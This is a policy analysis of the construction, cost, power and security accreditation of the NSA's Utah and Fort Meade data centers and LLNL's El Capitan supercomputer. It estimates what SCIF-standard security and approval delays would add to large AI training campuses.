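The NSA's construction requests to Congress list the planned power capacity, schedule and costs of two sites it owns: the Utah Data Center and the High Performance Computing Center at Fort Meade, Maryland, where the agency is headquartered. The Energy Department's nuclear weapons laboratories publish little about the security of their buildings but more about how they bring a new supercomputer into classified use.

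### Planning and building the Utah Data Center

The NSA began design work in November 2008 and chose a site at Camp Williams, a National Guard base about 26 miles south of Salt Lake City. Harvey Davis, the agency's director for installations and logistics, said Utah topped the list because electricity there was available and fairly cheap, according to WYSU's *Amid Data Controversy, NSA Builds Its Biggest Data Farm*. Fort Meade could not expand its power supply at the time, and Route Fifty's *$1B NSA 'spy' center underway in Utah* (2011) describes operations there as constrained since 2006. Analysts could work with the data from anywhere on the network, so Utah needed only about 100 technicians.

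*NSA Building Massive Data Center in Utah* (Schneier, 2009) noted that the first money came in 2009, when Congress put $181 million for the project into a war spending bill. DatacenterDynamics then reported another $800 million for a first phase. These sums are hard to reconcile with the budget forms. The NSA's requests and plans for fiscal years 2011 to 2013 add up to about $836 million of a $1,529.5 million project, which leaves about $693 million for the earlier years, less than the reported $981 million. Congress may have provided less than the reports suggested, or the reports may have counted some of the money twice.

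The Army Corps of Engineers, which manages military construction, ran the competition for the main contract. In its notice to bidders, copied in HigherGov's *Utah Data Center* (2009), the Corps allowed about 1,100 days for the work and warned that the schedule would be "very aggressive". On September 24, 2010, it chose a joint venture of Balfour Beatty, DPR and Big-D, according to McAlvain's *Utah Data Center*. The venture broke ground on January 6, 2011.

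September 28, 2013 is 1,100 days after the builders were selected, which fits the planned opening on October 1, 2013. Construction Dive reports that the center missed that opening date. But the halls were supposed to open in stages, and The Register's *NSA data centre launch delayed as power surges 'melt metal, zap racks'* reports that the first of four units was originally due in October 2012.

The completion date is uncertain. Many accounts give May 2014, but this is also the planned date in NSA's *FY 2011 Military Construction Program* (2010), a form the agency filled in before it had chosen the builders. Later writers may have copied the plan. The Corps was still doing its final inspection in October 2013, so the handover of the whole site came later.

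### What the size and cost figures count

The NSA designed the center for a "technical load" of 65 megawatts, meaning the power available to the computers. Cooling and other building systems need more, so The Register's figure of 65 megawatts for the whole facility's expected draw would be too low if the computers ever used their full allowance. The 65 megawatts is a design capacity, not a measurement. According to Data Center Knowledge, the first phase needed only 30 megawatts, and a 35-megawatt expansion was to follow.

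Published floor areas range from 1 million to 1.5 million square feet, but the computers occupy only 100,000. If the four halls are equal, each has 25,000 square feet and about 16 megawatts. The Corps' total of 1 million includes 900,000 square feet of technical support and office space. Nextgov's *Army awards $1.2 billion contract for NSA data center in Utah* (2010) gives 1.5 million because it also counts 500,000 square feet of support facilities, such as an electric substation, fuel storage and a visitor control center. Two companies give totals in between. McAlvain lists 1.4 million, and Jacobs' *Utah Data Center* lists 1.35 million of support and office space in addition to the halls.

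Only about 100 technicians work on site, so most of the "technical support and office" space presumably holds electrical and cooling equipment. WYSU calls the full 1.5 million square feet "top secret space", but that total includes fuel tanks and a visitor center, which can't be top secret space. The NSA planned to build the center as a SCIF, but its budget forms do not show where the accredited perimeter runs, so the SCIF could cover anything from the four halls to the whole main building.

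Reported costs range from $1.2 billion to $1.7 billion. Most can be matched to a stage of the budget.

| Reported cost | What it appears to count |
|---|---|
| $1.2 billion | The joint venture's contract to design and build the center |
| $1.4 billion | Construction without the computers. The NSA's form has $1,397 million for construction and a 5 percent contingency |
| $1.5 billion | The full construction budget of $1,529.5 million, which adds government supervision and the builders' design work |
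| $1.6 billion | An early plan for two phases of about $800 million each |
| $1.7 billion | The construction budget plus $208.4 million of "inventory" that the form credits to the site |

The last match is the least certain. ENR's *$1.7 Billion Data Center Project* used the $1.7 billion figure while companies were bidding, and that figure agrees with the "grand total" of $1,737.9 million on the NSA's form. But inventory on such forms normally means existing property, so the $208.4 million listed as inventory should not count as a cost of the new center.

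The construction budget also excludes $192 million for equipment and utilities and $67 million for planning and design, which the NSA expected to pay from other parts of its budget. The form does not show whether any of the $192 million was for computers. It lists only planned spending, and the public budget forms do not give the final cost.

### Ten electrical failures

Between August 9, 2012, and September 25, 2013, the center had ten arc faults, in which current jumps through the air between two conductors. The heat can melt metal and destroy nearby equipment. Each failure caused up to $100,000 in damage, according to Route Fifty's *Meltdowns zap NSA's giant new data center*. Almost all the published details come from one October 2013 Wall Street Journal article, which drew on project documents and unnamed officials. The agency and the Corps confirmed that failures had occurred, but not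 the Journal's whole account.

Investigators took six months to work out the causes of two of the failures. The builders brought in more than 30 independent experts, who ran 160 tests and spent 50,000 hours on the problem, or about 25 person-years. The Register reports that they reached no definitive conclusion.

The Corps also sent its own investigators, known as the Tiger Team. They blamed the decision to "fast-track" the project, which had let the builders bypass normal quality controls in design and construction. As a result, nobody had a clear plan of the electrical system, and the effect of changing one part was hard to predict. The team found no sign that the builders' proposed changes would prevent more failures. An unnamed person familiar with the construction told Forbes that the problem was inadequate wiring and equipment placed too close together.

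About a week after the Tiger Team's report, Corps officials were more optimistic. Norbert Suter, the Corps' head of construction operations for the project, said that the team had identified the cause and that the contractor was correcting it, according to Vermont Public's *NSA Says It Has 'Mitigated' Meltdowns At Utah Data Farm*. Corps spokesperson DeDe Cordell said that the team had found an airflow problem in the backup generators but no fault in the computers that controlled the electrical system, according to KSL's *NSA's Utah Data Center nearing final inspection*. The team's written doubts deserve more weight than these press statements because the investigators had examined the proposed repair and the Corps had a reason to reassure the public.

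Repairs were still under way 14 months after the first failure, and the Corps announced no finishing date. Reports that the failures delayed the center "for a year" are ambiguous. Route Fifty describes a year's delay to a center due to open in October 2013, which would move the opening to October 2014. But The Register describes the NSA as about to start some of its servers that same week. The year therefore probably runs from October 2012, when the first unit was due, to October 2013.

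### Did accreditation cause any of the delay?

The officials and project documents quoted in these reports attributed delays to the electrical system, the generators and untested cooling, and none attributed a delay to security accreditation. This is fairly good evidence that accreditation was not the main obstacle in 2013, since the Journal's reporters had access to internal documents and sources willing to criticize the project.

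It is weaker evidence that accreditation took no time. While the builders were repairing the electrical system, security officials could have inspected walls and alarms without adding to the delay, so a slow accreditation would have gone unnoticed. The NSA was also in an unusual position. It was building and running the center on behalf of ODNI, according to a release on the Department of War's NSA site. Because it also had its own authority to accredit SCIFs, it did not have to find a sponsor or wait for another agency's inspectors.

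The plan to start some servers during the Corps' final inspection suggests that the NSA may have accepted the center in parts. Those first servers could have been running tests without classified data. But if they were processing SCI, the agency must already have accredited at least one hall in some form. A campus with several halls would benefit from the same approach, because the first hall could start work while builders finished the rest.

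### The computing center at Fort Meade

The NSA built its next large data center at its Fort Meade headquarters, where it added a substation to address the power shortage. The agency planned 60 megawatts for the computers. Timmons Group, which did civil engineering for the project, lists about 70,000 square feet for critical equipment. *High Performance Computer Center (HPCC) 2*, a page by the builder, Kiewit, lists 570,000 square feet for the computing center, including support and office space. Fort Meade therefore has nearly as much power for computing as Utah in a much smaller building, with about 860 watts per square foot of equipment space compared with Utah's 650.

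Construction at Fort Meade seems to have gone more smoothly than in Utah. The Corps awarded a $564.7 million contract to a joint venture of Hensel Phelps and Kiewit, with completion estimated for September 1, 2015, according to AFCEA's *Fort Meade to Build New High-performance Computing Center*. Kiewit writes that the team finished design and construction in two and a half years, partly by having pipes and ductwork made in factories and delivered when the site was ready. Kiewit is advertising its own work, but there are no known reports of trouble like Utah's.

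The whole project took longer than the two and a half years. The NSA started its own design work in December 2010, almost two years before the planned contract award. After construction, the computers had to be installed, tested and approved. Route Fifty expected the center to start operating in 2016, so these steps may have taken several months to a year, but no public schedule lists accreditation separately.

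The Department of Defense's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2012 Budget Estimates* (2011) gives the data center's cost as $860.6 million, with the first module expected to be finished in June 2014 and the whole project in December 2015. The *Fiscal Year (FY) 2014 Budget Estimates* (2013) lists a lower cost of $792.2 million, with the whole project expected to be finished by January 2015. Press reports of an "$860 million" center therefore use the older budget.

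### How much of the budget was for security

These forms are the best public evidence of how much a government pays to secure a large data center. The table lists the line items that clearly concern security, in millions of dollars. The percentages are shares of construction cost before contingency, supervision and design: $1,330 million for Utah, and $748 million and then $675 million for Fort Meade.

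| Budget line | Utah (2010 form) | Fort Meade (2011 form) | Fort Meade (2013 form) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building security | 15.3 | 15.1 | No separate line |
| Perimeter security | 26.8 | 21.7 | 15.6 |
| Security during construction | 10.2 | 9.2 | 10.5 |
| Visitor control centers | 14.4 | 9.5 | No separate line |
| Vehicle control centers | 3.9 | 2.8 | No separate line |
| **Total of these lines** | **70.5 (5.3%)** | **58.2 (7.8%)** | **26.1 (3.9%)** |
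| "Building enhancements" | 111.3 | 65.2 | No separate line |
| **Total with enhancements** | **181.8 (13.7%)** | **123.4 (16.5%)** | **26.1 (3.9%)** |

The "building enhancements" line is the most important and the hardest to interpret. The NSA says it covers enhancements "for IT and security" that include construction as a SCIF and protection against terrorism, but does not break down the sum. Security was close to 5 percent of Utah's construction cost if most of the sum went on computer-related fittings, and nearly 14 percent if all of it went on the SCIF.

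The fall to 3.9 percent in the second Fort Meade form is probably an accounting change. The NSA still required SCIF construction, alarms and access control, but it had reorganized the budget into larger lines, such as "data hall" and "electrical systems", that may include those costs. Part of the saving could be real, because the NSA no longer mentioned a visitor center or a vehicle inspection building.

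The similar totals in the first two columns are also less informative than they look, because the NSA probably adapted the Utah estimate for Fort Meade instead of making an independent one. Both forms list exactly $19.38 million for preparing the site, although one site was a Utah airfield and the other was in Maryland, and several other lines differ by less than 3 percent. The NSA's 2011 request for Utah also repeats every line from the year before, so the forms do not show whether the security work cost what the agency had expected.

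None of the budget forms has a line for shielding, although Kiewit writes that the Fort Meade center has both TEMPEST protection and protection against HEMP, the electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion. Other agencies do list such costs. In the same 2013 budget volume, the Missile Defense Agency has separate lines for HEMP-protected buildings and power at a site in Romania. The NSA may have included the cost of shielding Fort Meade in the building, mechanical and electrical lines, so outsiders can't tell from the forms whether it was cheap.

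Some security spending is outside the construction budget. The Fort Meade forms list "Equipment / Furniture / IT & Security Fit-up" paid for from other funds, at $112 million in the first estimate and $40 million in the second. This spending can exceed the cost of construction. For an addition of about 28,000 square feet of SCIF space to an NSA building in Georgia, the agency requested $11.3 million for construction and expected to spend $13 million on the fit-up. Construction forms also exclude the annual cost of guards, inspectors and security clearances.

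Counting the full cost of fences and gates overstates the extra cost of handling secrets, because commercial data centers have them too. The government's versions are stronger. Fort Meade's fence has a K12 rating, meaning it can stop a 15,000-pound truck traveling at 50 miles an hour, and the center stands 300 feet behind it. A commercial developer considering accreditation would pay extra only for the difference between its usual fence and this one. The 300-foot gap mainly protects against bombs, but it also helps with leaked signals, which in open air would be about 30 dB weaker at the fence than 10 feet from the equipment.

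A reasonable planning range for security at a site like these is 5 to 15 percent of the building's cost, excluding guards and any shielding budgeted under other items. The share would be lower if the total included the computers. It might also fall on a larger site, since a visitor center or a gate does not have to grow in proportion to the number of halls, though a full metal shield would grow almost in proportion.

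Backup power probably added more to Utah's construction cost than security did. Utah's electrical work cost $649 million, nearly half the total, compared with $225 million at Fort Meade. The Corps required generators and batteries for Utah's entire load, while Kiewit lists 21 megawatts of backup capacity for Fort Meade. The sites differed in other ways, so backup power may not explain all of the $424 million gap, but the gap is more than twice the highest estimate of Utah's itemized security costs. An AI developer could save a great deal by letting training runs stop during power cuts and resume from a saved copy.

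Later projects confirm that NSA is willing to apply the SCIF standard to a whole building. NSA's *FY 2023 Military Construction Project Data* (2022) requests money for an $802 million building on the agency's Fort Meade campus and specifies that the entire structure would meet the standard. The budget form again does not list the cost of meeting the standard separately.

### El Capitan and the Energy Department's rules

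El Capitan is a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) in California, where scientists use it to model nuclear weapons without test explosions. Of the known classified machines, it most closely resembles an AI training cluster. It topped the world ranking in November 2025 with 1.809 exaflops (1.809 quintillion calculations per second), according to LLNL (2025). Nextgov/FCW's *Lynx supercomputing cluster enters production at Lawrence Livermore* (2026) still called it the world's fastest in June 2026.

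El Capitan has a theoretical peak of 2.79 exaflops, according to Science & Technology Review's *Introducing El Capitan* (2024). It uses AMD's MI300A, an accelerator that combines a GPU with an ordinary processor. AMD rates each chip at about 61 trillion high-precision calculations per second, so the peak implies roughly 45,000 of them. The Top500 world ranking of supercomputers lists a power draw of about 30 megawatts during the benchmark, nearly half the technical load of the whole Utah Data Center.

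Live Science's *World's fastest supercomputer 'El Capitan' goes online* gives El Capitan's cost as $600 million. That figure is for the machine, since the laboratory already had a computing center to put it in. It is not comparable with the Utah figures, which are mostly for buildings and power equipment.

AI training uses less precise arithmetic, which the chips perform much faster. At AMD's rating of about 980 trillion such calculations per second, 45,000 chips would have a peak of 44 exaflops. Running at a third of that speed, they could complete the example training run of 10^26 calculations in about 80 days, compared with nearly a year on Venado at Los Alamos. A classified site therefore already has enough computing power for a large training run, although there is no public record of anyone using El Capitan for this, and weapons scientists would have to give up the whole machine for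 months.

Livermore's weapons data is Restricted Data, which the Energy Department protects under the Atomic Energy Act with its own rules for buildings, computers and people. Staff who work with the most sensitive weapons data need the department's Q clearance. Rooms where classified equipment is left out overnight must generally be vaults or "vault-type rooms", which have approved locks and alarms. ICD 705 would apply only if El Capitan also held SCI. El Capitan is therefore evidence that the government can secure a very large computer, but not that a computer hall of that size has been accredited as a SCIF.

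The department's sites also share classified computing. Livermore is the main data center for the Enterprise Secure Network Hub, a classified system that lets nuclear weapons sites work on designs together, according to LLNL (2026). NNSA, which oversees the laboratories, has added a commercial cloud to the large machines it owns.

### From open testing to classified work

Livermore ran El Capitan as an unclassified machine for most of a year. *El Capitan Readiness L2 Summary* (LeGendre and Bertsch, 2025) describes its delivery, testing and transfer. On March 13, 2025, laboratory staff presented the plan for the following months to users in *El Capitan Systems LC User Meeting* (England, Tomaschke and Futral, 2025).

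| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| March to May 2024 | The supplier, Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), delivers and installs the computing hardware |
| June 2024 | System administrators get access, and the first users follow on an unclassified network |
| October 2024 | The laboratory formally accepts the machine |
| March 17, 2025 | Planned start of the move to the classified side |
| By July 2025 | Early users are running classified work |
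| September 2025 | Planned start of regular production |

Before the buyer accepted the machine as working, HPE had to run tests covering nuclear physics, climate, molecular dynamics and a neural network, among other subjects. Livermore also ran large unclassified simulations. One divided space into 97.5 billion small cells, called zones, and achieved four times the throughput of the older Sierra supercomputer with half as many nodes.

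Before the machine could join the classified environment, the Energy Department required a review by its three weapons laboratories, Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia. The review tested engineering readiness, checking whether the hardware had arrived, the software worked and the users had instructions. Its published criteria do not cover walls, alarms or leaked signals. The security approvals must have been separate, and the laboratory has not published them.

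When the move began, staff planned to start one of the main file systems empty and told users that no data would be preserved. Starting empty keeps old files, including any malicious ones, out of the classified system. It would not remove altered firmware from the processors, network cards and power controllers, and the presentation does not mention a check for this. Staff planned to test the machine again after the move, with a small group of "friendly" early users, before opening it more widely.

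The transfer to classified use was quick. It took at most four months, after about nine months of testing and open use from June 2024 to March 2025. Regular production was due two months later. The laboratory did not have to rebuild the computer to change networks, presumably because the machine had been in a suitable building from the start.

### Why the order matters for AI hardware

As with Venado, a period of open use lets staff find early faults while the manufacturer can still inspect the machine freely and take back broken parts. If 2 percent of El Capitan's 45,000 accelerators failed during open testing, the laboratory could return the 900 failed units. The savings would be larger at a site with several hundred thousand chips.

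For the same reason, a developer should run a building's power and cooling at full load before asking for final accreditation, even if this delays it. Utah's electrical failures happened during testing, before the Corps had handed over the center, and more than 30 outside experts could come in to investigate. In an operating SCIF, each expert would have needed a clearance or an escort, and staff would have had to shut down or protect the classified systems while the experts worked.

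Open testing creates security risks. Journalists from ServeTheHome toured El Capitan shortly before its classified work began and published photographs of its circuit boards. Most of what they saw was probably already public, but a hostile visitor might have tried to do more than take photographs. Suppliers and early users also had access to the system for months beforehand. An AI developer could reduce this risk by supervising visitors, limiting remote access and replacing or checking firmware before the system moves to secure use.

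A developer would also have to choose what to run during the tests. Livermore used unclassified scientific programs, so a leak would have done little harm. A developer that tested its new cluster by training its best model would leave the weights unprotected during the months when the most outsiders had access. It could instead use an old model, or an artificial workload that puts the same strain on the chips and network.

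Livermore could still do open work after the move. ScienceBlog's *El Capitan supercomputer dominates three global rankings* describes how scientists use Tuolumne, a smaller unclassified system with the same processors as El Capitan, for fusion, earthquake and drug research. An AI developer that kept its early experiments outside the air gap would need a similar machine, because code that works on one type of chip may fail on another.

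## Size, cost and build time beside an AI training campus

The largest AI training campuses of late 2026 have 13 to 19 times as much power for their computers as the NSA planned for the Utah Data Center. They also cost far more, mainly because of their chips. Walls, alarms and shielding that could be accredited would probably be a small part of such a campus's cost, but leaving the chips idle during a slow approval would be very expensive.

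### The sites side by side

The best public figures on AI campuses come from Epoch AI, a research organization that estimates the size and cost of data centers from satellite images, permits and company statements. It ranks sites by IT power, the electrical capacity available to the computing hardware. Total power also covers cooling, lighting and losses in the power equipment. In its *Methodology*, Epoch AI assumes that total power is about 1.2 times IT power at sites run by the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 times elsewhere, unless it has better evidence for a particular site. The NSA's "technical load" is the closest equivalent to IT power.

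| Site | IT power | Total power | Floor area | Capital cost | Construction time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah Data Center | 65 MW (design) | Not published | 1 million sq ft, with 100,000 for computers | $1.4 billion, without computers | 33 months planned, but took longer |
| Fort Meade computing center | 60 MW (design) | Not published | 570,000 sq ft, with 70,000 for critical equipment | $0.79 billion, without computers | About 30 months |
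| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 1,246 MW | About 1,740 MW | Not listed | About $47 billion, with computers | 21 months so far |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 MW | About 1,240 MW | Not listed | $39.3 billion, with computers | 32 months so far |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 824 MW | About 1,180 MW | About 4 million sq ft | $31.2 billion, with computers | 29 months |

Colossus 2, which SpaceXAI owns, was the largest AI data center operating in late November 2026, but it had only just taken the lead. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, dated November 6, listed it at 946 megawatts, behind New Carlisle, where Amazon owns the chips and Anthropic uses them. About 80 percent of Epoch AI's power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the top two could be wrong.

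Some entries in the table are calculations. Epoch AI's latest published cost for Colossus 2 covers 946 megawatts, and the $47 billion in the table applies the same cost per megawatt to 1,246 megawatts. The total power figures for Colossus 2 and New Carlisle use Epoch AI's standard ratios, while Abilene's is eight times Epoch AI's estimate for one building. The construction costs for the two NSA sites include a 5 percent contingency but not government supervision or the builders' design work.

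Two accounts of the same site can seem to conflict if one gives IT power and the other gives total power. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports that New Carlisle passed one gigawatt in March 2026. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* gives 910 megawatts of IT power for the same month. Multiplying by 1.2 to convert IT power to total power gives 1,092 megawatts, so both accounts can be right.

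Floor area is the least reliable column in the table. Epoch AI does not list it, and the figure for Abilene comes from a gentic.news fact sheet that gives no source for it. The order of magnitude is plausible, since *Inside a multibillion dollar AI data center* (Goldman and Rapp, 2026) describes AI sites that span millions of square feet, compared with 100,000 to 300,000 for an older data center. If the figure is right, Abilene has about 206 watts of power for computing per square foot, about three times Utah's 65.

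The AI campuses also went up much faster for their size. Utah and Fort Meade each added about 2 megawatts per month of construction, compared with 28 at Abilene, 32 at New Carlisle and 59 at Colossus 2. But the gap is much smaller for the first usable part of each site. The Department of Defense's *Military Construction, Defense-Wide* (2012) planned 18 months from the start of construction to Fort Meade's first data center module, and the NSA originally expected Utah's first hall to take about 21. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, the first building was running 16 months after land clearing began, and New Carlisle's first seven buildings took about as long. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* reports that the site's first chips were running in under eight months, but SpaceXAI started with an existing building.

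The NSA dates are planned dates, and the Utah center ran about a year late. Still, the agency thought it could open a first hall built to the SCIF standard in not much more time than an AI developer now takes. AI developers are faster overall mostly because they put up larger buildings, and more of them at once. One Abilene building has 103 megawatts of IT power, more than the whole Utah center.

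### Cost per megawatt

The two NSA budgets cover buildings, power and cooling, while the cost figures for AI sites also include computers. Their costs per unit of power are therefore not directly comparable.

| Project | Calculation | Cost per megawatt | Computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah Data Center | $1,397 million / 65 MW | $21.5 million | Excluded |
| Fort Meade computing center | $786 million / 60 MW | $13.1 million | Excluded |
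| Amazon's government plan | $50 billion / 1,300 MW | $38.5 million | Apparently included |
| QTS Eagle Mountain, an AI campus in Utah | $11.5 billion / 304 MW | $37.8 million | Included |

The last row is a projection from Epoch AI's *QTS Eagle Mountain*. The campus should be complete in the second half of 2027, and Meta may use it.

Utah's figure also needs adjusting for inflation. The cost of NSA office buildings gives a rough measure. In 2012 the agency budgeted $541.50 per square foot for a new one at Fort Meade. The Department of Defense's *FY 2026 Military Construction, Defense-Wide* (2025) lists $751.11 per square foot for another there, an increase of 39 percent. With the same increase, Utah's $21.5 million per megawatt would be about $30 million today, and Fort Meade's $13.1 million about $18 million. The two office buildings differ in size and design, and data center electrical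 equipment may have risen in price faster than offices. If prices had instead risen 4 percent a year for 14 years, Utah would cost about $37 million per megawatt, which is close to Amazon's figure, although Utah's excludes computers.

The NSA buildings should be compared with the construction cost alone of an AI campus. Epoch AI assumes construction costs $12 million per megawatt, including land and utilities. Cleanview gives $9 million to $11 million per megawatt for a "powered shell", a finished data center without chips. After adjusting for inflation, Utah's building cost about two and a half times Epoch AI's figure per megawatt, and Fort Meade's about one and a half times.

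Filling both buildings with AI hardware at Epoch AI's $26 million per megawatt would bring the total cost per megawatt to about $56 million for Utah and $44 million for Fort Meade. An AI campus costs $38 million per megawatt, so Utah would cost 47 percent more and Fort Meade 16 percent more.

Most of that excess is probably not due to secrecy. Electrical work cost $10 million per megawatt at Utah and less than $4 million at Fort Meade, which explains about three-quarters of the cost difference between the two sites. Commercial costs also vary widely. Chase Lochmiller, head of Abilene's developer Crusoe, put the cost of the company's data centers at $19.2 million per megawatt including gas power plants, according to Cleanview. That is more than Fort Meade cost in today's money, for a site with no known SCIF. Two NSA buildings are too few to separate the cost of security from the cost of choices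 about electrical work and power supply.

### Why Amazon's figure matches Epoch AI's

Epoch AI estimates each campus's cost by multiplying its IT power by a fixed $38 million per megawatt, regardless of the chips or the opening date. Every site in its directory therefore has almost the same cost per megawatt, and the Eagle Mountain cost figure depends only on that campus's estimated power.

The figure for Amazon is "up to" $50 billion divided by "nearly" 1.3 gigawatts, both of which are rounded limits. Amazon may have set its budget with a similar rule of thumb, in which case the match shows only that two organizations priced AI hardware alike. Computers make up about two-thirds of the cost in Epoch AI's model and probably a similar share of Amazon's, so even large differences between the buildings would change the total only slightly.

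The match also depends on how one reads Amazon's undefined "compute capacity".

| If Amazon's 1.3 gigawatts is | Epoch AI's cost per megawatt on that basis | Amazon's $38.5 million is |
|---|---|---|
| Power for the AI servers alone | $44 million | 13% lower |
| IT power, which adds other computing equipment | $38 million | 1% higher |
| Total power, at 1.2 times IT power | $32 million | 21% higher |

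The $44 million figure comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). Epoch AI's newer figure is lower almost entirely because the denominator changed, not because prices fell. Epoch AI now counts 14 percent more equipment in each megawatt, and $44 million divided by 1.14 is $38.6 million.

On the last reading, Amazon's plan would cost about $9 billion more than Epoch AI's model predicts. Accreditation could account for some of that, but so could spreading the capacity over several smaller sites or buying more expensive chips.

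The unknown split between classified and unclassified regions weakens the comparison further. Suppose accreditation doubled the cost of a classified building, adding $12 million per megawatt. If a tenth of Amazon's capacity were classified, the extra cost would be $1.6 billion, or 3 percent of the plan, which is too small to detect in figures this rough. If nine-tenths were classified, it would be $14 billion, which should be visible unless Amazon had saved money elsewhere. The match is therefore weak evidence against a very high premium in a mostly classified plan, and no evidence that accreditation is cheap.

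### How much security would add

A direct estimate starts from the cost of building a SCIF, which Area Development says averages $350 to $1,000 per square foot. Plante Moran puts larger SCIFs at around $500, with small or complex ones often exceeding $1,000, and Bisnow's *Shielding Secrets While Adding Lounges* reports that costs frequently exceed $500. The NSA's $751 for its newest office building, which must meet the SCIF standard throughout, is within Area Development's range.

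These prices cover a whole room or building, including ordinary floors, lights and air conditioning. An AI campus's budget already includes those, so adding the full price would count them twice. Plante Moran also assumes that every worker must be a US citizen, which is stricter than the published rules and would raise the price.

The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) Costing Guidance* (2012) estimates the extra cost separately. It takes the price per square foot of an ordinary office building and adds percentages for the SCIF's features. For a SCIF of at least 50,000 square feet inside the United States, the additions are:

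- **Construction:** 70 percent without shielding, or 140 percent with it.
- **Security labor:** 80 percent for a low-threat site without shielding, and up to 130 percent for a high-threat site with it.

The total premium is therefore 150 to 270 percent of the cost of an office. In 2012 the Department of Defense budgeted $203 per square foot for a 44,000-square-foot office building in Texas, or about $280 today with the same 39 percent inflation. At that cost, the premium is $420 to $760 per square foot.

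A third basis is the security spending in the NSA's Utah budget, which came to $70 to $180 per square foot of the main building, or about $100 to $250 in today's dollars. The range depends on how much of the "building enhancements" line was for security.

The next table applies all three to Abilene in two cases, one with a quarter of the floor accredited and one with all of it. The percentages are shares of the campus's $31.2 billion capital cost.

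| Basis | Added cost per sq ft | 1 million sq ft accredited | 4 million sq ft accredited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah budget, clear security items only | $100 | $0.1 billion (0.3%) | $0.4 billion (1.3%) |
| Utah budget, with all "enhancements" | $250 | $0.25 billion (0.8%) | $1.0 billion (3.2%) |
| Army Corps, low threat, no shielding | $420 | $0.42 billion (1.3%) | $1.7 billion (5.4%) |
| Army Corps, high threat, shielding | $760 | $0.76 billion (2.4%) | $3.0 billion (9.7%) |
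| Trade estimate, low | $350 | $0.35 billion (1.1%) | $1.4 billion (4.5%) |
| Trade estimate, high | $1,000 | $1.0 billion (3.2%) | $4.0 billion (12.8%) |

The Army Corps probably overstates the cost of security labor at a large site. Its method would add about $170 million for labor to the NSA's newest office building, a 760,000-square-foot project. The agency budgeted $10 million, about 1 percent of the contract, for clearances and the time workers lose waiting for escorts. Security during construction was also about 1 percent of the construction cost at Utah and Fort Meade. The NSA may pay some of its inspectors from other budgets, but that is unlikely to explain a seventeenfold difference. The Corps's guidance expired in 2014, and its 70 percent figure includes soundproofing that a server hall may not need.

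But it may understate the cost of shielding, because the model is for offices, which need much smaller power filters and cooling openings than an AI hall. No public source gives a price for shielding an AI hall.

A fully accredited campus could plausibly add 1 to 5 percent to capital cost if officials accept distance or foil as protection against leaked signals, and possibly 10 percent or more if they require full metal shielding. These shares depend on Epoch AI's power estimate. If Abilene's actual power were at the low end of the estimate's usual error range, the campus would have cost about $22 billion, and the highest figure in the table would rise from 13 to 18 percent.

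The premium is proportionally larger for a company that builds the data center but doesn't own the chips. Construction accounts for about $9.9 billion of Abilene's cost in Epoch AI's model, so $0.4 billion to $3 billion of security would add 4 to 30 percent to the builder's bill. None of these figures includes guards, clearances or escorts after the site opens.

### What a month of delay costs

If an owner writes off a campus evenly over five years, each month it stands idle loses one-sixtieth of its capital cost, or about 1.7 percent. That is about $190 million a month for an $11.5 billion campus, $520 million for Abilene, $655 million for New Carlisle and $790 million for Colossus 2. Three idle months therefore cost as much as a 5 percent security premium, and the 12 to 18 months that lawyers give for a typical accreditation would cost 20 to 30 percent of the capital cost.

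The five-year rule is crude because buildings last much longer than chips. The table shows how the monthly loss at Eagle Mountain changes under other assumptions.

| Assumption | Loss per idle month |
|---|---|
| The whole campus loses its value over 5 years | $192 million |
| Computers lose their value over 5 years and buildings over 20 | $146 million |
| The owner has not yet bought the computers, and buildings last 20 years | $15 million |

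Interest on $11.5 billion at 8 percent a year would add about $77 million a month. Chips may also lose value faster at first than an even write-off implies, since newer chips soon compete with them. If the owner expected to earn more from the campus than it cost, the lost income would exceed the write-off.

AI developers also fall behind competitors when a campus opens late. Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, a campus that would have been the largest if it had opened on time would have about 30 percent of the largest campus's capacity if it opened a year late with the same chips, and 17 percent if it opened 18 months late.

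The NSA was under much less financial pressure. If Utah's $1.4 billion construction cost is written off over 20 years, the buildings lose about $6 million in value a month, so a year's delay cost roughly $70 million plus the value lost on any computers that were waiting. An AI developer would lose more than that in three weeks at Eagle Mountain under either of the table's first two assumptions. An approval process that is tolerable for an agency building can therefore be too slow for a campus full of chips, even if it has the same requirements for both.

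### Accreditation before, during or after construction

The cost of accreditation depends heavily on when it happens relative to the chip purchase. The next table uses Eagle Mountain as an example because Epoch AI estimates that a building there takes 14 months from land clearing to operation. The table assumes that all three buildings go up together, that approvals take 12 to 18 months, and that the chips are in place when construction ends.

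| Timing of the approvals | Campus opens after | Chips stand idle for | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before land clearing | 26 to 32 months | No time | Little |
| Alongside construction | 14 to 18 months | Up to 4 months | Up to $770 million |
| After construction | 26 to 32 months | 12 to 18 months | $2.3 billion to $3.5 billion |

If the developer settles the sponsor, security plan and design before clearing any land, only the final inspection and signature are left for the end. The delay costs little money, because the developer has not yet bought the chips and can order newer ones when the building is ready. But a year of approvals would nearly double the wait for the first building and put the developer well behind a competitor that started construction at once.

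Overlapping the two is the fastest option, and in its rules ODNI already assumes they will overlap for most of the work. Some approvals, such as approval of the security plan, still have to come first, so a real project would take somewhat longer than the table shows.

Construction under supervision may also be slower. Thousands of people worked around the clock on Abilene's first two buildings, according to Cleanview, and Gentic.news lists more than 6,400 workers at the site's peak. Security staff on a SCIF project would have to check, badge and search all of them. At the groundbreaking for the NSA's Utah data center, Senator Orrin Hatch predicted 5,000 to 10,000 construction and development jobs, according to NSA's *Groundbreaking Ceremony Held for $1.2 Billion Utah Data Center* (2011). His number was a politician's forecast and probably counted people who were not all on site at once,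 but it suggests that the NSA's security staff had to plan for a similar number of workers.

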